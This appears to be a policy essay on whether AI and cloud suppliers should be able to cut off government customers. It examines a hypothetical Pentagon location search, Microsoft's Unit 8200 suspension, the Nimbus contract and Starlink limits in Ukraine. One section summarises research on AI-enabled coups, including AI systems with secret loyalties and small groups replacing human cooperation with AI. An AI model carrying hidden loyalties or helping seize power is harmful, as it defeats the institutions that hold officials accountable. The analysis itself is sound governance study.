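The agency's own lawyers would probably see the project first. The armed forces also formally review the legality of weapons. Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* (2026) traces one duty to conduct these reviews to Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which requires states to review new weapons and methods of warfare. The United States never ratified that protocol, but Pentagon policy also requires weapons reviews. A program that sorts location records is not a weapon, so this review would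 not normally cover it, even if a military office ran the search.

Other government lawyers might approve the purchase. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to obtain a week or more of a person's location history from a phone company. The Defense Intelligence Agency told a senator in 2021 that it did not read the ruling as applying to data it bought. A lawyer who took the same view could clear the project in a memo that nobody outside the agency read. Fewer people may also be available to object. *Governance as a “Blocker”*, a commentary on Hegseth's AI strategy, warns that the Pentagon was giving officials more power to waive requirements while losing the procurement staff who would use that power carefully.

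Inspectors general, the watchdogs inside federal agencies, are more independent and can demand internal records. One has already investigated something close to the imagined project. In September 2023, the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported that three of the department's agencies had bought and used phone-location data without following privacy rules. One official had used it to track colleagues. This is good evidence that the system can find misuse without a supplier's help. But the investigation covered 2019 and 2020, so its findings came about three years late. Inspectors general can also only recommend that an agency stop, and the president can remove them. Trump dismissed about seventeen in January 2025, and a judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors.

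The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approves national security wiretaps, would probably never hear of the search, because an agency needs the court's permission to intercept communications but not to buy records on the open market. The court's history also gives reason for caution about secret review. From 2006 its judges allowed the government to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, after hearing only the government's side. In 2015 a federal appeals court held that the statute they had relied on had never authorised this. The American Civil Liberties Union could bring that case because Edward Snowden had leaked one of the secret orders.

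Congress has more power than any of these bodies. It can demand documents, cut off funding and change the law. Its intelligence committees may learn of classified projects, although members cannot freely tell the public what they hear. Congress already knows that the government buys data. In April 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have required a court order for many of these purchases, but the Senate did not pass it.

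People on the list could sue, but they would first have to show that the search had harmed them. The Supreme Court has made this difficult when the surveillance is secret. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), it dismissed a challenge to the Army's monitoring of civilian political activity because the plaintiffs had shown only that the programme discouraged them from speaking. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), it rejected a suit by lawyers and journalists because they could not prove that the government would intercept their calls. Even if a plaintiff has proof, the government may withhold the evidence as a state secret. Anthropic could not easily sue on behalf of the people on the list. Tillipman notes that a developer generally cannot assert other people's constitutional rights, though it can claim a breach of its own contract.

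A criminal trial would give someone on the list a better chance, because a defendant can challenge how the government obtained its evidence. But the agency could use the list to deny permits or order inspections without going to trial. These institutions can do a good deal about an abuse once somebody exposes it, but most would need a leak or a complaint to start, and a secret search could run for years before one came.

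### The argument from democratic authority

Officials also object to shut-off rights on principle. Emil Michael said that the military's rules could not be "in the hands of one private company", as Toh and Mullins quote him. Trump accused Anthropic of forcing the Pentagon to obey its "Terms of Service instead of our Constitution". Spelled out, the argument has three premises:

1. Elected officials answer to the public for how the state uses force and its other powers.
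2. The law limits what those officials may do, and public institutions enforce it.
3. A company answers to no voters.

On this view, a supplier should not be able to overrule a lawful decision and should leave suspected violations to the institutions responsible for handling them.

Elections give officials an authority that no supplier has. If a president starts an unpopular war, voters can punish the president's party. If every company whose software the army used could stop the war, policy would depend on whichever company objected most. But voters cannot judge a search they have never heard of, and the official who ordered it may be several levels below anyone they elected. A majority may also approve of an agency tracking members of an unpopular religious group, which is one reason constitutions protect rights from majorities.

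So the argument depends heavily on the law, and surveillance law has not kept up with AI. When Congress wrote much of it, an agency that bought millions of location records still needed a large staff to identify the people in them. The cost of that staff limited surveillance even where the statutes did not. A language model can do much of that work cheaply, so an agency can now learn far more about far more people from the same legal purchase.

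Supporters of the government's position reasonably reply that Congress should fix the law. A company that fills the gap makes a rule that nobody voted for, and its competitor may make the opposite one. ITIF's *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* (2026) reports that Daniel Castro warned against using the supply chain designation to force terms on a company, but still thought elected lawmakers should settle the wider question. The full article, published by Tech Policy Press under the same title, adds that constitutional and statutory limits already apply when the government monitors Americans. This is a good reason to prefer legislation to usage policies, but legislation gives less protection to people whose records an agency searches before Congress acts. The failure of the 2024 bill suggests that Congress could take a long time.

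The executive also interprets the law it has to obey. Tillipman writes that under an "any lawful use" term, the government is "the first and often only interpreter in the moment". Courts can correct it later, but the phone-records programme ran for nine years under court orders before an appeals court rejected the legal theory behind it. During those years, a developer that had promised to support any lawful use would have had little basis for refusing to help, since a court had approved the programme.

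Anthropic answers to its owners, its customers and the courts, none of which represents the public, but this does not oblige a company to sell the state whatever it wants. A printer who declines a government job does not govern anyone by doing so, and the government can find another printer. Tillipman observes that contractors routinely restrict how the government uses their products.

The objection that a developer has no public mandate is much more serious once officials depend on the product. Months after ordering Claude's removal, the Pentagon was still moving work off it, and a sudden withdrawal then would have affected soldiers who had no say in the contract. The objection is therefore a strong argument against stopping service without warning, but a weak one against stating restrictions before the sale or leaving when the contract ends.

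A government could avoid the problem by depending less on suppliers. Toh and Mullins want it to rebuild its own capacity to develop and oversee military AI, and to accept the extra cost. Grogan (2026) argues in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that a government should hold the weights of the models it uses, so that a supplier could not take them away by changing its policy. Either approach would address the complaint about private vetoes, but it would also remove an outsider who might notice a violation. The government's internal checks would therefore have to be better than they are now.

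### When officials will not obey the courts

The whole disputes process assumes that the government will accept a final ruling against it. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) considers what could happen if it did not. Anyone trying to seize power has always needed the cooperation of many people, including soldiers, administrators and intelligence analysts, and coups have failed because such people refused. If AI systems can do their work, a small group may no longer need them. The paper warns of systems that are loyal to a particular leader, systems with secret loyalties, and small groups with exclusive access to the most powerful models.

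This might begin with the location search. A president who planned to stay in office after losing an election might want the names of everyone who had attended opposition meetings. Compiling them would once have taken a large team of analysts, some of whom might have refused or gone to the press. With a capable model, a few loyal officials could do it. Meanwhile the developer would still be performing its contract, waiting for an answer from a contracting officer who ultimately reports to the same president.

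No government has yet seized power in this way. The argument relies on the history of coups and a judgement about how much official work AI can replace, and that share is growing quickly. Even a small chance of such a disaster is a good reason not to make every supplier promise unconditional service.

But the argument supports a contractual shut-off right less than it first seems to. A developer facing a coup would hardly worry about damages for breach of contract. It would need the ability to stop the model, which it does not have on an air-gapped network, and the plotters could threaten its staff wherever the model ran. Training models to refuse to help with an illegal seizure of power would work in more places, at least until someone retrained them. A government could also agree to such refusals in advance without letting a company judge its ordinary operations.

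Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think the leaders of AI companies might also try to take power. If one company could switch off the software that an army relied on, its chief executive could use that power to help one side in a constitutional crisis. The risk of a power grab is therefore a reason not to give any single developer an off switch, just as it is a reason not to allow unlimited government use.

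### The developer as judge

A developer with a shut-off right shares several of the faults that critics find in the government. It interprets its own rules, and its commercial terms let it act on a reasonable suspicion. A customer who thinks the suspicion is mistaken may have nobody independent to appeal to before the service stops. However, under GSA's clause a supplier cannot make material changes to its terms after the sale unless the agency agrees, so Anthropic could not discover an objectionable project and then write a rule against it.

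The developer may also know less than an inspector general or a judge. An agency searching location records might be looking for a kidnapped child under a warrant that Anthropic has never seen, and its prompts could look much like those in an illegal search. An inspector general can ask for the warrant, but the developer may have to guess from the text on its own servers.

Money could distort the developer's judgement. It has a reason to overlook misuse if it earns hundreds of millions of dollars from the agency, or to find misuse if the two are in a dispute over payment. Government officials have biases too, but the law at least gives the public some means of exposing those biases. The people on the location list cannot vote out a developer's board, and would have trouble forcing the developer to enforce a usage policy that was never a promise to them.

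The developer does have two advantages. It can act on the day it finds a violation, and its power is narrower than the state's, since it can take away a tool but cannot search a home or arrest anyone. The harm from a mistaken shutoff depends on what is shut off. If Anthropic wrongly blocked only the location project, a few analysts would lose some days of work, but if it wrongly cut off an ambulance dispatch system, people could die before anyone corrected the error.

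This makes the rule of performing first and disputing later much easier to defend for the ambulance system than for the location search. It also suggests a role for the developer that doesn't require a shut-off. A developer that noticed the search could report it to the agency's inspector general, who can obtain the warrant, the internal memo and the list, and the service would keep running during the inquiry. But the developer could do this only if its contract let it see enough of the prompts to become suspicious.

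## Cloud and AI services in Israel: one supplier cut off a unit, two reportedly agreed not to

In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud and AI services for a unit of Israel's Ministry of Defense, after finding evidence that supported press reports of mass surveillance. Google and Amazon also sell cloud services to the Israeli government, under a contract called Project Nimbus. A month after Microsoft acted, journalists reported that this contract bars the two companies from suspending service even if Israel breaks their terms. These companies mostly supply Israel with storage and computing power rather than language models. But like an AI developer, a cloud supplier has to find out about misuse before it can suspend service over it, and its customer may be able to move to a competitor.

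### How Microsoft learned about the recordings

Unit 8200, the Israeli army's main signals intelligence unit, intercepts phone calls and other communications. On 6 August 2025 The Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call, reported that the unit kept a huge archive of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review* (2026) recounts the report's claim that the unit collected and analysed millions of mobile calls a day. The army transcribed and translated what it intercepted and checked the results against its own AI systems for choosing air strike targets, according to Daily Sabah's *Microsoft curbs some services to Israel over mass Gaza surveillance*.

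Microsoft had investigated its work for the ministry once before. The Associated Press had reported earlier in 2025 that the ministry was using Azure in the war in Gaza, as SecurityWeek notes, and employees had complained. In May, Microsoft (2025) announced that its own staff and an outside firm had interviewed dozens of employees, read documents, and found no evidence that the ministry had broken Microsoft's terms. The company added that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own machines, or what happened in the ministry's government cloud, which other companies supplied.

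The August article gave Microsoft a more precise allegation to check. On 15 August the company hired the law firm Covington & Burling, supported by technical consultants, and announced that its standard terms prohibited storing calls obtained through mass surveillance of civilians. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith (2025), told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the investigators had examined the company's own records, including financial statements, emails and internal messages. They did not open the ministry's files, because Microsoft promises customers that it will not read their content in this kind of inquiry. The company's records contained information about the ministry's use of AI services and of Azure storage in the Netherlands.

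Microsoft can tell from records like these that a customer stores a great deal of data and pays for AI services, but not what the data is. An archive of drone video might produce a similar bill. Microsoft needed The Guardian's reporting, which drew partly on sources outside the company, to interpret the records. Smith acknowledged that those sources had information Microsoft could not access. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* says the company then gave the ministry a chance to show that it had kept to the terms, but does not disclose the ministry's answer.

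Microsoft had reasonable grounds to act, because its internal records matched parts of the detailed press reports and the customer evidently had not cleared itself. But The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* points out that nobody examined the contents of the data. If The Guardian's sources had been wrong about what the unit was recording, Microsoft could have learned this only from the ministry.

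An AI developer that cannot read prompts might have even less evidence of how a customer uses its product than a cloud supplier, whose bills reflect the storage of an enormous archive. An agency that wanted to search phone-location records could ask a model to write a short program, then run that program on the agency's own computers. Its bill would look like that of any office that uses the model for coding.

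### What Microsoft switched off

Smith announced on 25 September that Microsoft had "ceased and disabled" certain subscriptions, including particular storage and AI services, but the company did not publish a list. An Azure subscription is an account that groups services for billing and administration. Internal Microsoft data tied several of the ministry's subscriptions to Unit 8200, according to the reporting that Daily Sabah summarises, so the company could close those accounts without cutting off the rest of the ministry.

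Most of the relationship continued. Smith told employees that the decision did not affect Microsoft's work protecting Israel from cyberattacks. In June 2026 the company was still supplying the ministry with software, professional services, Azure and AI services such as translation. Bet Levi (2025) reported in *Microsoft cuts Unit 8200 off its cloud and AI services* that the army had also long relied on Microsoft for ordinary IT. Closing every account would probably have disrupted a lot of work unrelated to the phone calls.

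Microsoft relied on its standard commercial terms, which applied to the ministry as to other customers. A US agency that had bought the same services on the General Services Administration's terms might have been able to treat the suspension as a breach of contract.

The Times of Israel's *IDF blocked from some Microsoft services after storing surveillance data* reports that Israeli officials heard about the decision the week before the announcement. In practice they had far more warning, because the Guardian had published its article 50 days before the announcement and Microsoft had publicly opened its second review 41 days before. According to The Yeshiva World's *EVIDENCE AT RISK*, an Israeli security official called the decision unilateral but said that preparations had been under way for weeks.

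Those weeks gave the unit something close to a wind-down period, although Microsoft never announced one. A supplier that investigates carefully and hears the customer's side can hardly avoid giving such notice, because the customer then knows to start copying its files. A faster decision would have given the unit less time to move the recordings, but it would have been based on the newspaper article alone.

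### Where the recordings went

The Guardian reported that Unit 8200 moved its archive out of the Netherlands soon after the first article, apparently to Amazon's cloud business, AWS. Neither AWS nor the Israeli army responded to requests for comment, according to The American Israelite's *Microsoft cuts off Israeli military unit over mass surveillance allegations*. Microsoft was more cautious in its final account, citing only press reports that the ministry "apparently planned" to transfer the data to a competitor. The unit had time and a strong reason to move the archive, so the transfer is likely, but the public evidence for it comes mainly from unnamed sources.

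If the unit moved its archive in August, the accounts Microsoft closed were already largely empty. An Israeli security official told reporters in September 2025 that the decision had not damaged the army's operational capabilities. Officials would probably say this even if it were false, but it is consistent with the unit having made copies in advance. The unit also lost some AI services, and neither side has said how long it took to replace them.

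A US criminal case has since shown that the unit did not save everything. US prosecutors accuse Mahmoud al-Muhtadi, a man from Gaza, of taking part in the attacks of 7 October 2023. Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, collected 50 recordings of calls made that day on two of his phone lines and gave six to the FBI. According to The Yeshiva World, a Shin Bet representative then told the FBI that Israeli authorities had been unable to open the originals since September 2025 because Microsoft had blocked the services that held them.

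Al-Muhtadi has asked the court to stop authenticating the six recordings. By mid-October 2026 there was no report of a ruling. The originals may still exist on Microsoft's servers, and the court may accept the FBI's copies. Still, this is the most concrete harm from the cut-off to become public, and it affects people who had no part in the dispute. Prosecutors may lose evidence about a massacre, and a defendant may be unable to check whether a recording is genuine.

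Microsoft chose a narrow remedy, but it still affected another agency's evidence. Because the company did not look inside the accounts, it could not know whether they held the only original of something important. A partial suspension that disabled the AI tools first and left the files readable for longer might have avoided the problem. However, the unit could have used the extra time to copy the rest of the archive.

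### Pressure from employees and rights groups

Microsoft staff had campaigned against the contract for months. A group called No Azure for Apartheid protested at company events, and Microsoft fired five employees in connection with the protests, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft moves to block Israeli military from using some Azure cloud*. Democracy Now!'s *Google and Amazon Violated Their Own Terms of Service* (2025) credits current and former workers with the cut-off, whereas Smith thanked The Guardian. The protests probably made the issue harder to ignore, but Microsoft changed its position only after the newspaper supplied details it could check.

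A government customer may worry more about the employees' part in this than about the terms of service, because it can read the terms before signing but cannot predict when a campaign by the supplier's staff will succeed.

Rights groups thought Microsoft had done too little. In a letter published in its *Palestine* (2025), Human Rights Watch joined Amnesty International, Access Now and others in asking the company to suspend all business that contributed to grave abuses by Israeli government bodies. In May 2026 five groups, including the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), asked Microsoft to publish the findings of its investigation. Shortly afterwards, news outlets reported that the company had fired its general manager for Israel. EFF complained that the public had to infer whether the investigation had led to the firing.

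Microsoft closed the inquiry in June 2026 with the same factual findings as in September. The Decoder noted that Microsoft's final account does not mention the departures of staff in Israel. The company promised stricter checks before it signs national security contracts, and periodic reviews when a project or the political situation changes. It has also given employees an anonymous way to report concerns. It said it wanted to make its decisions more predictable for customers. Checks before signing are the least disruptive of these measures because nobody depends on the service yet, but they cannot catch a customer that later changes what it does.

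Microsoft is also reviewing how it oversees employees who hold security clearances in countries outside the United States. It gives few details, but one likely difficulty is that the law may forbid these employees to tell head office what the foreign government is doing. OpenAI's cleared engineers at the Pentagon could have the same problem if secrecy rules stopped them from informing the executives who decide whether to suspend the service.

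The dispute has since reached the Dutch Data Protection Authority, where the campaign group Ekō and a Dutch organisation, The Rights Forum, filed a complaint on 7 December 2026, according to i24NEWS's *Microsoft faces Dutch privacy complaint over alleged Israeli surveillance of Palestinians* (2026). The complaint concerns Al Munasseq, an app through which Palestinians request Israeli permits to work, get medical care, pray or visit family. The groups allege that Microsoft's servers in the Dutch town of Middenmeer run monitoring, security and authentication functions for the app. Anadolu Agency's *Rights groups accuse Microsoft of facilitating Israeli ‘apartheid’ via military permit app* reports that the groups rely on records from a whistleblower inside Microsoft, and that Amnesty's Security Lab has reviewed those records.

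If the allegation is right, the 2025 cut-off left much of the disputed work in place. The app is also a harder case than the phone archive. Palestinians had no use for the archive, but a patient who needs a permit to reach a hospital depends on the app working that day, even if they object to it. A regulator may be better suited to this problem than a supplier with an off switch, because it can order a company to change how it handles personal data while the service stays up, and can fine it up to 4% of its annual worldwide turnover for certain violations.

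### What the Nimbus contract reportedly forbids

Israel agreed the $1.2 billion Nimbus deal with Google and Amazon in 2021. In late October 2025, The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported some of its terms, drawing on people familiar with the negotiations and leaked documents from Israel's finance ministry, including a final version of the contract. *No restrictions and a secret wink*, +972's article as republished by The Wire, describes two unusual demands. The first bars the companies from restricting how Israel uses their products, even when the use breaches their terms of service. The second requires them to secretly alert Israel if a foreign court orders them to hand over the country's data.

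According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Israel/OPT*, the first demand bars the companies from suspending or withdrawing Israel's access, even if Israel has violated their terms. The ban covers intelligence and military units as well as civilian ministries.

Both companies denied evading any legal obligations. That addresses the charge about foreign court orders, but they could still have agreed not to suspend the service. Israel's finance ministry said the suggestion that it makes companies break the law was baseless. Google had said in 2024 that ministries using Nimbus agree to follow its terms of service, which could be true even if it had promised not to cut them off. The terms would still bind the ministries, so Google could object to a forbidden use and perhaps claim damages while continuing to provide the service.

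The evidence for the ban on suspension is strong because the reporters had a final version of the contract. They also explained why Israel wanted the ban. According to Misbar's *‘Wink Mechanism’* (2025), officials feared that employees or shareholders might push the companies to withdraw, and that activists might use European laws to sue the companies or press them to end their business with Israel.

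The leaked contract does not show that Google and Amazon violated their own terms of service, as the headline on Democracy Now!'s summary claims. A supplier does not break its own terms by agreeing not to enforce them, and the contract cannot show whether Israel has used Nimbus in a forbidden way. How the contract's ban on restricting Israel's use would apply to AI models is also unclear. If Google supplied a model with a filter that blocked requests to rank people as targets, Israel could argue that the filter restricts its use of the product just as a suspension would.

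More evidence about Amazon came out in November 2026. Perspektif's *İsrail’in Filistinlileri İzlemek İçin Amazon’un Bulut Sistemini Kullandığı Ortaya Çıktı* (2026) reports that the Guardian obtained documents showing that the Israeli army had uploaded 3.5 million photographs to Amazon's cloud to track Palestinians with face recognition. Skai.gr's *Guardian* (2026) adds that the army allegedly stored videos and confidential intelligence material there too. The photographs are separate from the phone calls, so they do not confirm that the calls moved from Microsoft to Amazon.

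Sigmalive's *Πώς ο ισραηλινός στρατός χρησιμοποιεί την τεχνολογία της Amazon* (2026) reports that the army had told Amazon about the face recognition. Microsoft kept the right to act but did not know what Unit 8200 was storing until journalists published it. Amazon apparently did know about a large surveillance project, but had reportedly given up the right to stop it. Better monitoring would have helped Microsoft, but it would have made little difference at Amazon unless the company was willing to break its contract.

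### Whether the cut-off stopped the surveillance

Microsoft stopped providing the services it had identified, which ended its own part in the project and forced the unit to move. It probably did not stop the surveillance, since the unit had time to copy most of the archive and could turn to a competitor that had reportedly promised never to suspend it. The Palestinians whose calls the unit recorded are therefore unlikely to be much better protected. Lawfare presented the episode as proof that private companies can use "kill switches" to limit state surveillance. Companies can limit the surveillance they host, but in this case the limit probably lasted only until the unit finished moving.

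There is little sign that the cut-off deterred anyone else. Google and Amazon were four years into a contract that they could not change without Israel's consent. The Guardian reported, citing people familiar with the negotiations, that Microsoft's bid for Nimbus suffered because it refused some of Israel's demands. The demands it refused have not been made public. If one of them was the ban on suspension, Microsoft lost a very large contract by keeping its right to shut off service, and other suppliers may conclude that they should give up theirs.

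Israel had already seen the danger of losing a service when it negotiated the Nimbus terms in 2021, and after the events of 2025 other governments can see it too. Under a supplier's standard terms, a customer may be cut off after a newspaper investigation, with about a week's formal notice. The obvious precautions are to negotiate the suspension clause away before signing, keep copies of important files elsewhere and have a second supplier ready. A customer with something to hide may also move work onto its own machines, where Microsoft has said it cannot see what happens.

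Keeping copies of data and having a second supplier help everyone who depends on a service legitimately. With them, al-Muhtadi's recordings would have been available to the court whatever Microsoft did. But the same precautions let a unit that is breaking the rules continue after a supplier cuts it off, and a supplier's promise never to suspend service protects misuse as well as ordinary work.

A stored recording is the same file on any company's servers, so the unit could move its archive within weeks. Replacing a language model can take more or less time than that, depending on how the customer uses it. The Pentagon needed months to replace Claude in its intelligence and data systems, but an agency that uses a model only to pick names out of a list could switch to another developer's model in an afternoon. If a developer closed the whole account, the agency might have the forbidden search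 running again by the next day, while systems with Claude built into them would take months to repair.

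## Starlink in Ukraine: a supplier's decisions during combat

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, runs Starlink, a satellite internet service that the Ukrainian army has used since 2022 to connect its troops, fly drones and direct artillery. It is the best-documented example of a supplier limiting a service in the middle of an operation, which is what the Pentagon feared from Anthropic. The case is evidence only about the risk of a shutdown, because Starlink is not an AI model and nobody has suggested that SpaceX was trying to stop abuses like mass surveillance. People often confuse three episodes from 2022 and 2025. Two more followed in autumn 2026, after the US government had taken over some of the decisions.

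### The refused request near Crimea

In 2022 Ukraine sent sea drones to attack Russian warships in occupied Crimea, and the drones lost their connection on the way. Walter Isaacson wrote in a 2023 biography of Musk that Musk had switched off coverage to stop the attack. The Washington Post had printed an extract and then published a correction, quoted in Jalopnik's *Musk Turned Off Starlink In Crimea Before Ukraine Attack On Russia*. According to the correction, Musk had disabled coverage within 100 km of the Crimean coast before the attack began.

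Musk said he disabled nothing, but turned down an emergency request from Ukrainian officials to enable Starlink as far as Sevastopol (Snopes, 2023). He said that agreeing would have made SpaceX "explicitly complicit in a major act of war" (Fortune, 2023). Isaacson accepted this and took the blame for the error, but his correction relied on what Musk now told him. Eyewitnesses later told Ukrainska Pravda that Musk had cut the coverage during the attack (Euromaidan Press, *UP*).

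The witnesses may have seen the drones cross the 100 km line. An operator watching a screen can't tell a drone that has left the coverage area from one whose connection somebody has cut. Musk's account is therefore more likely, though no public record shows whether it is true.

If he is right, SpaceX declined to extend a service rather than withdrawing one. This normally does much less harm, because an army can plan around a service it never had. But according to Isaacson, the Ukrainians thought coverage reached Crimea, so they launched a mission that could not work. A supplier that restricts a service needs to tell its users exactly where the limits are, or they may discover them during an operation. Mykhailo Podolyak, an adviser to President Volodymyr Zelensky, blamed the lack of service for civilian deaths, but we can only guess how much damage the drones would have done to the fleet.

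### The reported cut-off near Kherson

The second episode involved terminals that were already working. In September 2022, as Ukrainian troops advanced near the southern city of Kherson, Musk told a senior engineer at SpaceX's California offices to cut coverage in the area, according to three people familiar with the order who spoke to Reuters for a July 2025 investigation (Deccan Herald's *Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service as Ukraine retook territory* (2025)). Engineers deactivated at least a hundred terminals, according to Brovko's summary (*Reuters*) for the Ukrainian outlet Babel.

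Euromaidan Press' *Musk orders Starlink shutdown near Kherson in 2022* reports that troops lost communications, surveillance drones disconnected, and artillery units struggled to aim. Ukrainian forces had been trying to surround Russian positions at Beryslav, a town east of Kherson. A Ukrainian military official told Reuters that "the encirclement stalled entirely" and then failed. SpaceX called the report inaccurate, according to Particle.news' *New Reports Reveal Musk Ordered Starlink Blackout During Ukraine Counteroffensive*.

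The evidence for the outage is fairly strong, because Ukrainian officials and advisers described it separately from the people who knew about the order. The evidence that it caused the encirclement to fail is weaker, because it comes mainly from one unnamed official, and armies have an incentive to blame a failed manoeuvre on somebody else. Ukraine recaptured Beryslav and Kherson that autumn, but the outage may still have done harm, since a failed encirclement lets enemy soldiers escape and fight elsewhere.

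### The threat during the minerals talks

In February 2025, three sources told Reuters that US negotiators seeking access to Ukraine's critical minerals had raised the possibility of cutting off the country's Starlink service (Shalal and Roulette, in *Exclusive-US could cut Ukraine’s access to Starlink internet services over minerals*), though nobody cut it off that month. Musk denied the report the next day, according to The Kyiv Independent's *US threatens to shut off Starlink if Ukraine won't sign minerals deal*.

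If the sources were right, the threat came from a government that did not own the network. The threat had no direct military effect, but it could have weakened Ukraine's position in the talks, because Ukrainian negotiators had to consider what their army would do without Starlink.

### Moving decisions to the US government

After 2022, SpaceX and US officials tried to end Musk's control over some of these decisions. According to Isaacson, government agencies paid for more Starlink service in Ukraine, and the military worked out the terms. In June 2023 the Pentagon confirmed that it was buying Starlink for Ukraine.

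SpaceX also built Starshield, a version of Starlink for governments and their armed forces. Starshield's biggest customer is the Pentagon. SpaceX values its Starshield contracts with the US government at more than $6 billion, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Wins More Than $6 Billion in Starshield Government Contracts*. Ukraine does not buy Starshield directly from SpaceX. In November 2026, a senior Ukrainian diplomat said Ukraine had access through a contract with the US government that would expire in 2027, and that it urgently wanted talks on a new one (The Straits Times' *Ukraine's Starshield contract with US expires next year, diplomat says* (2026)).

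Requests to extend coverage now go to Washington too. Zelensky said that Ukraine's defence ministry had asked the US for approval, and more than $1 billion in funding, to use Starlink over Russian territory, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Sought Trump’s Approval to Use Starlink on Russian Territory, Zelenskyy Says*. Ukrainian officials had made a similar request to Musk in 2022.

This is roughly what critics of private vetoes recommend, because an elected government decides and the supplier carries out the decision. But this arrangement protects the customer only if the customer is the government that decides, and Ukraine still depended on someone else's permission.

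### The speed limit of October 2026

Ordinary Starlink terminals work on drones flying at up to 160 km/h, so drone operators use Starshield for missions that need more speed. On 14 October 2026, Ukrainian troops found that their Starshield terminals were losing connection on fast-moving drones. Meduza's *Ukrainian military says SpaceX restricted Starlink terminals without warning* (2026) reports that one commander sent Ukrainska Pravda a video of two drones that climbed, lost their connection and could not continue. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Zelensky, said the army had received no warning and that a number of missions had failed. Officials also said the restriction slowed the interceptor drones that shoot down Russian Shahed attack drones.

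The restriction left slower-moving terminals working, which made it seem much milder than the Kherson outage. But for a drone that has to catch another drone, a speed limit is nearly as bad as no connection. Throttling an AI model could affect users just as unevenly. An office drafting letters would hardly notice, but a system that checks every radar contact might become useless.

Accounts conflict over who imposed the limit. Two US officials and a Western official told Reuters that the order came from inside the White House, and that Pentagon leaders received a message that the service needed to be slowed (The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026)). At the time, Washington was pressing Ukraine to stop attacking Russian oil refineries. Musk wrote that the US government owned and controlled Starshield, and that any limit was therefore up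 to the military or the president. Trump said he had not ordered it and did not know who had.

Other reporters traced the decision to Musk. According to Meduza's *Did Trump know Musk was about to restrict Ukraine’s military Starlink service?* (2026), sources told The Wall Street Journal that Musk had ordered the restrictions and that SpaceX then contacted the White House to agree on a statement saying the two had coordinated. CBS News's *Musk chose to restrict Ukraine's access to SpaceX satellite network, sources say* gives a similar account, citing people familiar with the matter. The Telegraph reported that Musk had proposed the limit to Trump, and one of its sources said Trump had agreed.

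Musk probably started the slowdown, since sources cited by three outlets say he had the leading role. It is much less clear whether he had permission. The government's contracts gave it a say over the service, but SpaceX evidently kept the technical means to slow it. CNA's *Trump says did not order curb to Starshield for Ukraine* (2026) reports that the White House later asked the company to restore service. Officials would not have needed to ask if they could have lifted the limit themselves.

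Ukrainian units also had trouble finding out when the limit ended, and for ten days drone crews had to test the connection to know whether it would hold. On 15 October, Ukrainian media reported that Starshield had fully resumed (Meduza, *Order to restrict Starlink’s operations in Ukraine came from White House*, 2026), while a defence ministry source told Reuters that moving terminals worked only up to 160 km/h. Trump later said the restrictions were gone, but Ukrainian forces still had disruptions on 23 October (Euronews, *Starlink restrictions not lifted in Ukraine despite Trump's claims*, 2026). The next day, Ukraine said the connections were stable again (Cirrone, *Ukraine regains critical Starlink service after restrictions disrupt drone operations*, 2026).

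### A second limit that nobody admits to

On 12 November, Zelensky reported that Starshield terminals were again losing their connection at 161 km/h, along the front line and over occupied territory. An unnamed Ukrainian official told Axios that 10% of missions had failed on the first day because of the restrictions, 50% on the second and 100% on the third. SpaceX answered, "This is false. There has been no change." UNITED24 Media reported both statements in *Ukraine Says 100% of Missions Are Failing Under Starshield Restrictions*.

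The 100% figure presumably covers missions that needed a fast connection in the affected areas, since it cannot describe everything the Ukrainian army was doing. The official did not give a number of flights. Zelensky was more specific, saying that the limit had kept interceptors from catching jet-powered Shaheds and had let some Russian strikes through. Three days later he warned that the restrictions were making it harder to intercept Russian drones, with winter approaching and Ukraine's energy system at risk (Scripps News' *Zelenskyy warns Starshield restrictions threaten Ukraine’s energy defenses ahead of winter* (2026)).

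*Who capped Ukraine's Starshield?* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that by early December Musk was saying he had restricted only Starlink, Ukrainian officials said SpaceX had told them of a technical issue, and NATO could not tell who was responsible. On 2 December the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said Starshield was not yet operating in Ukraine because its contracts were not final (Militarnyi, *Rubio*, 2026). His statement is hard to reconcile with the diplomat's account of a contract expiring in 2027, unless the two were talking about different agreements.

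A technical fault is possible, but Ukraine's military investigated and concluded that the limits were systematic. The repeated threshold of about 160 km/h, the same as for ordinary Starlink, supports that conclusion. The matching threshold might also mean that the terminals had fallen back to ordinary service, perhaps because of a contract problem. That would have affected the crews in the same way, even if nobody had decided to obstruct Ukraine's drones.

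### Blocking Russian terminals

SpaceX can also switch off terminals selectively, and Ukraine has wanted it to because Russian forces were using Starlink too. In the first half of 2026, Ukraine's defence ministry began verifying terminals in the country and putting approved ones on a "white list", which it was updating once a day. Компьютерное Обозрение's *Внесені в «білий список» Starlink працюють, а термінали росіян* reports that the first batch of approved terminals worked and Russian terminals were blocked.

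Here the customer decided who should have service, and the supplier enforced the decision one terminal at a time. This is far more precise than cutting off a region, where friendly units lose service too, but a Ukrainian unit with a new or unregistered terminal may have to wait for verification. A government could similarly list the offices allowed to use an AI model, and the developer could block stolen accounts. However, such a list would not stop misuse by an approved office.

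### The search for a substitute

European governments have looked for an alternative to Starlink since at least the minerals talks. In March 2025 the French satellite company Eutelsat was in talks with the EU about serving Ukraine. Its OneWeb network had about 600 satellites and Starlink had about 7,000, according to *Reuters* (Novaya Gazeta Europe, 2025). Eutelsat said it could match Starlink's coverage and response times in Europe and deploy equipment quickly.

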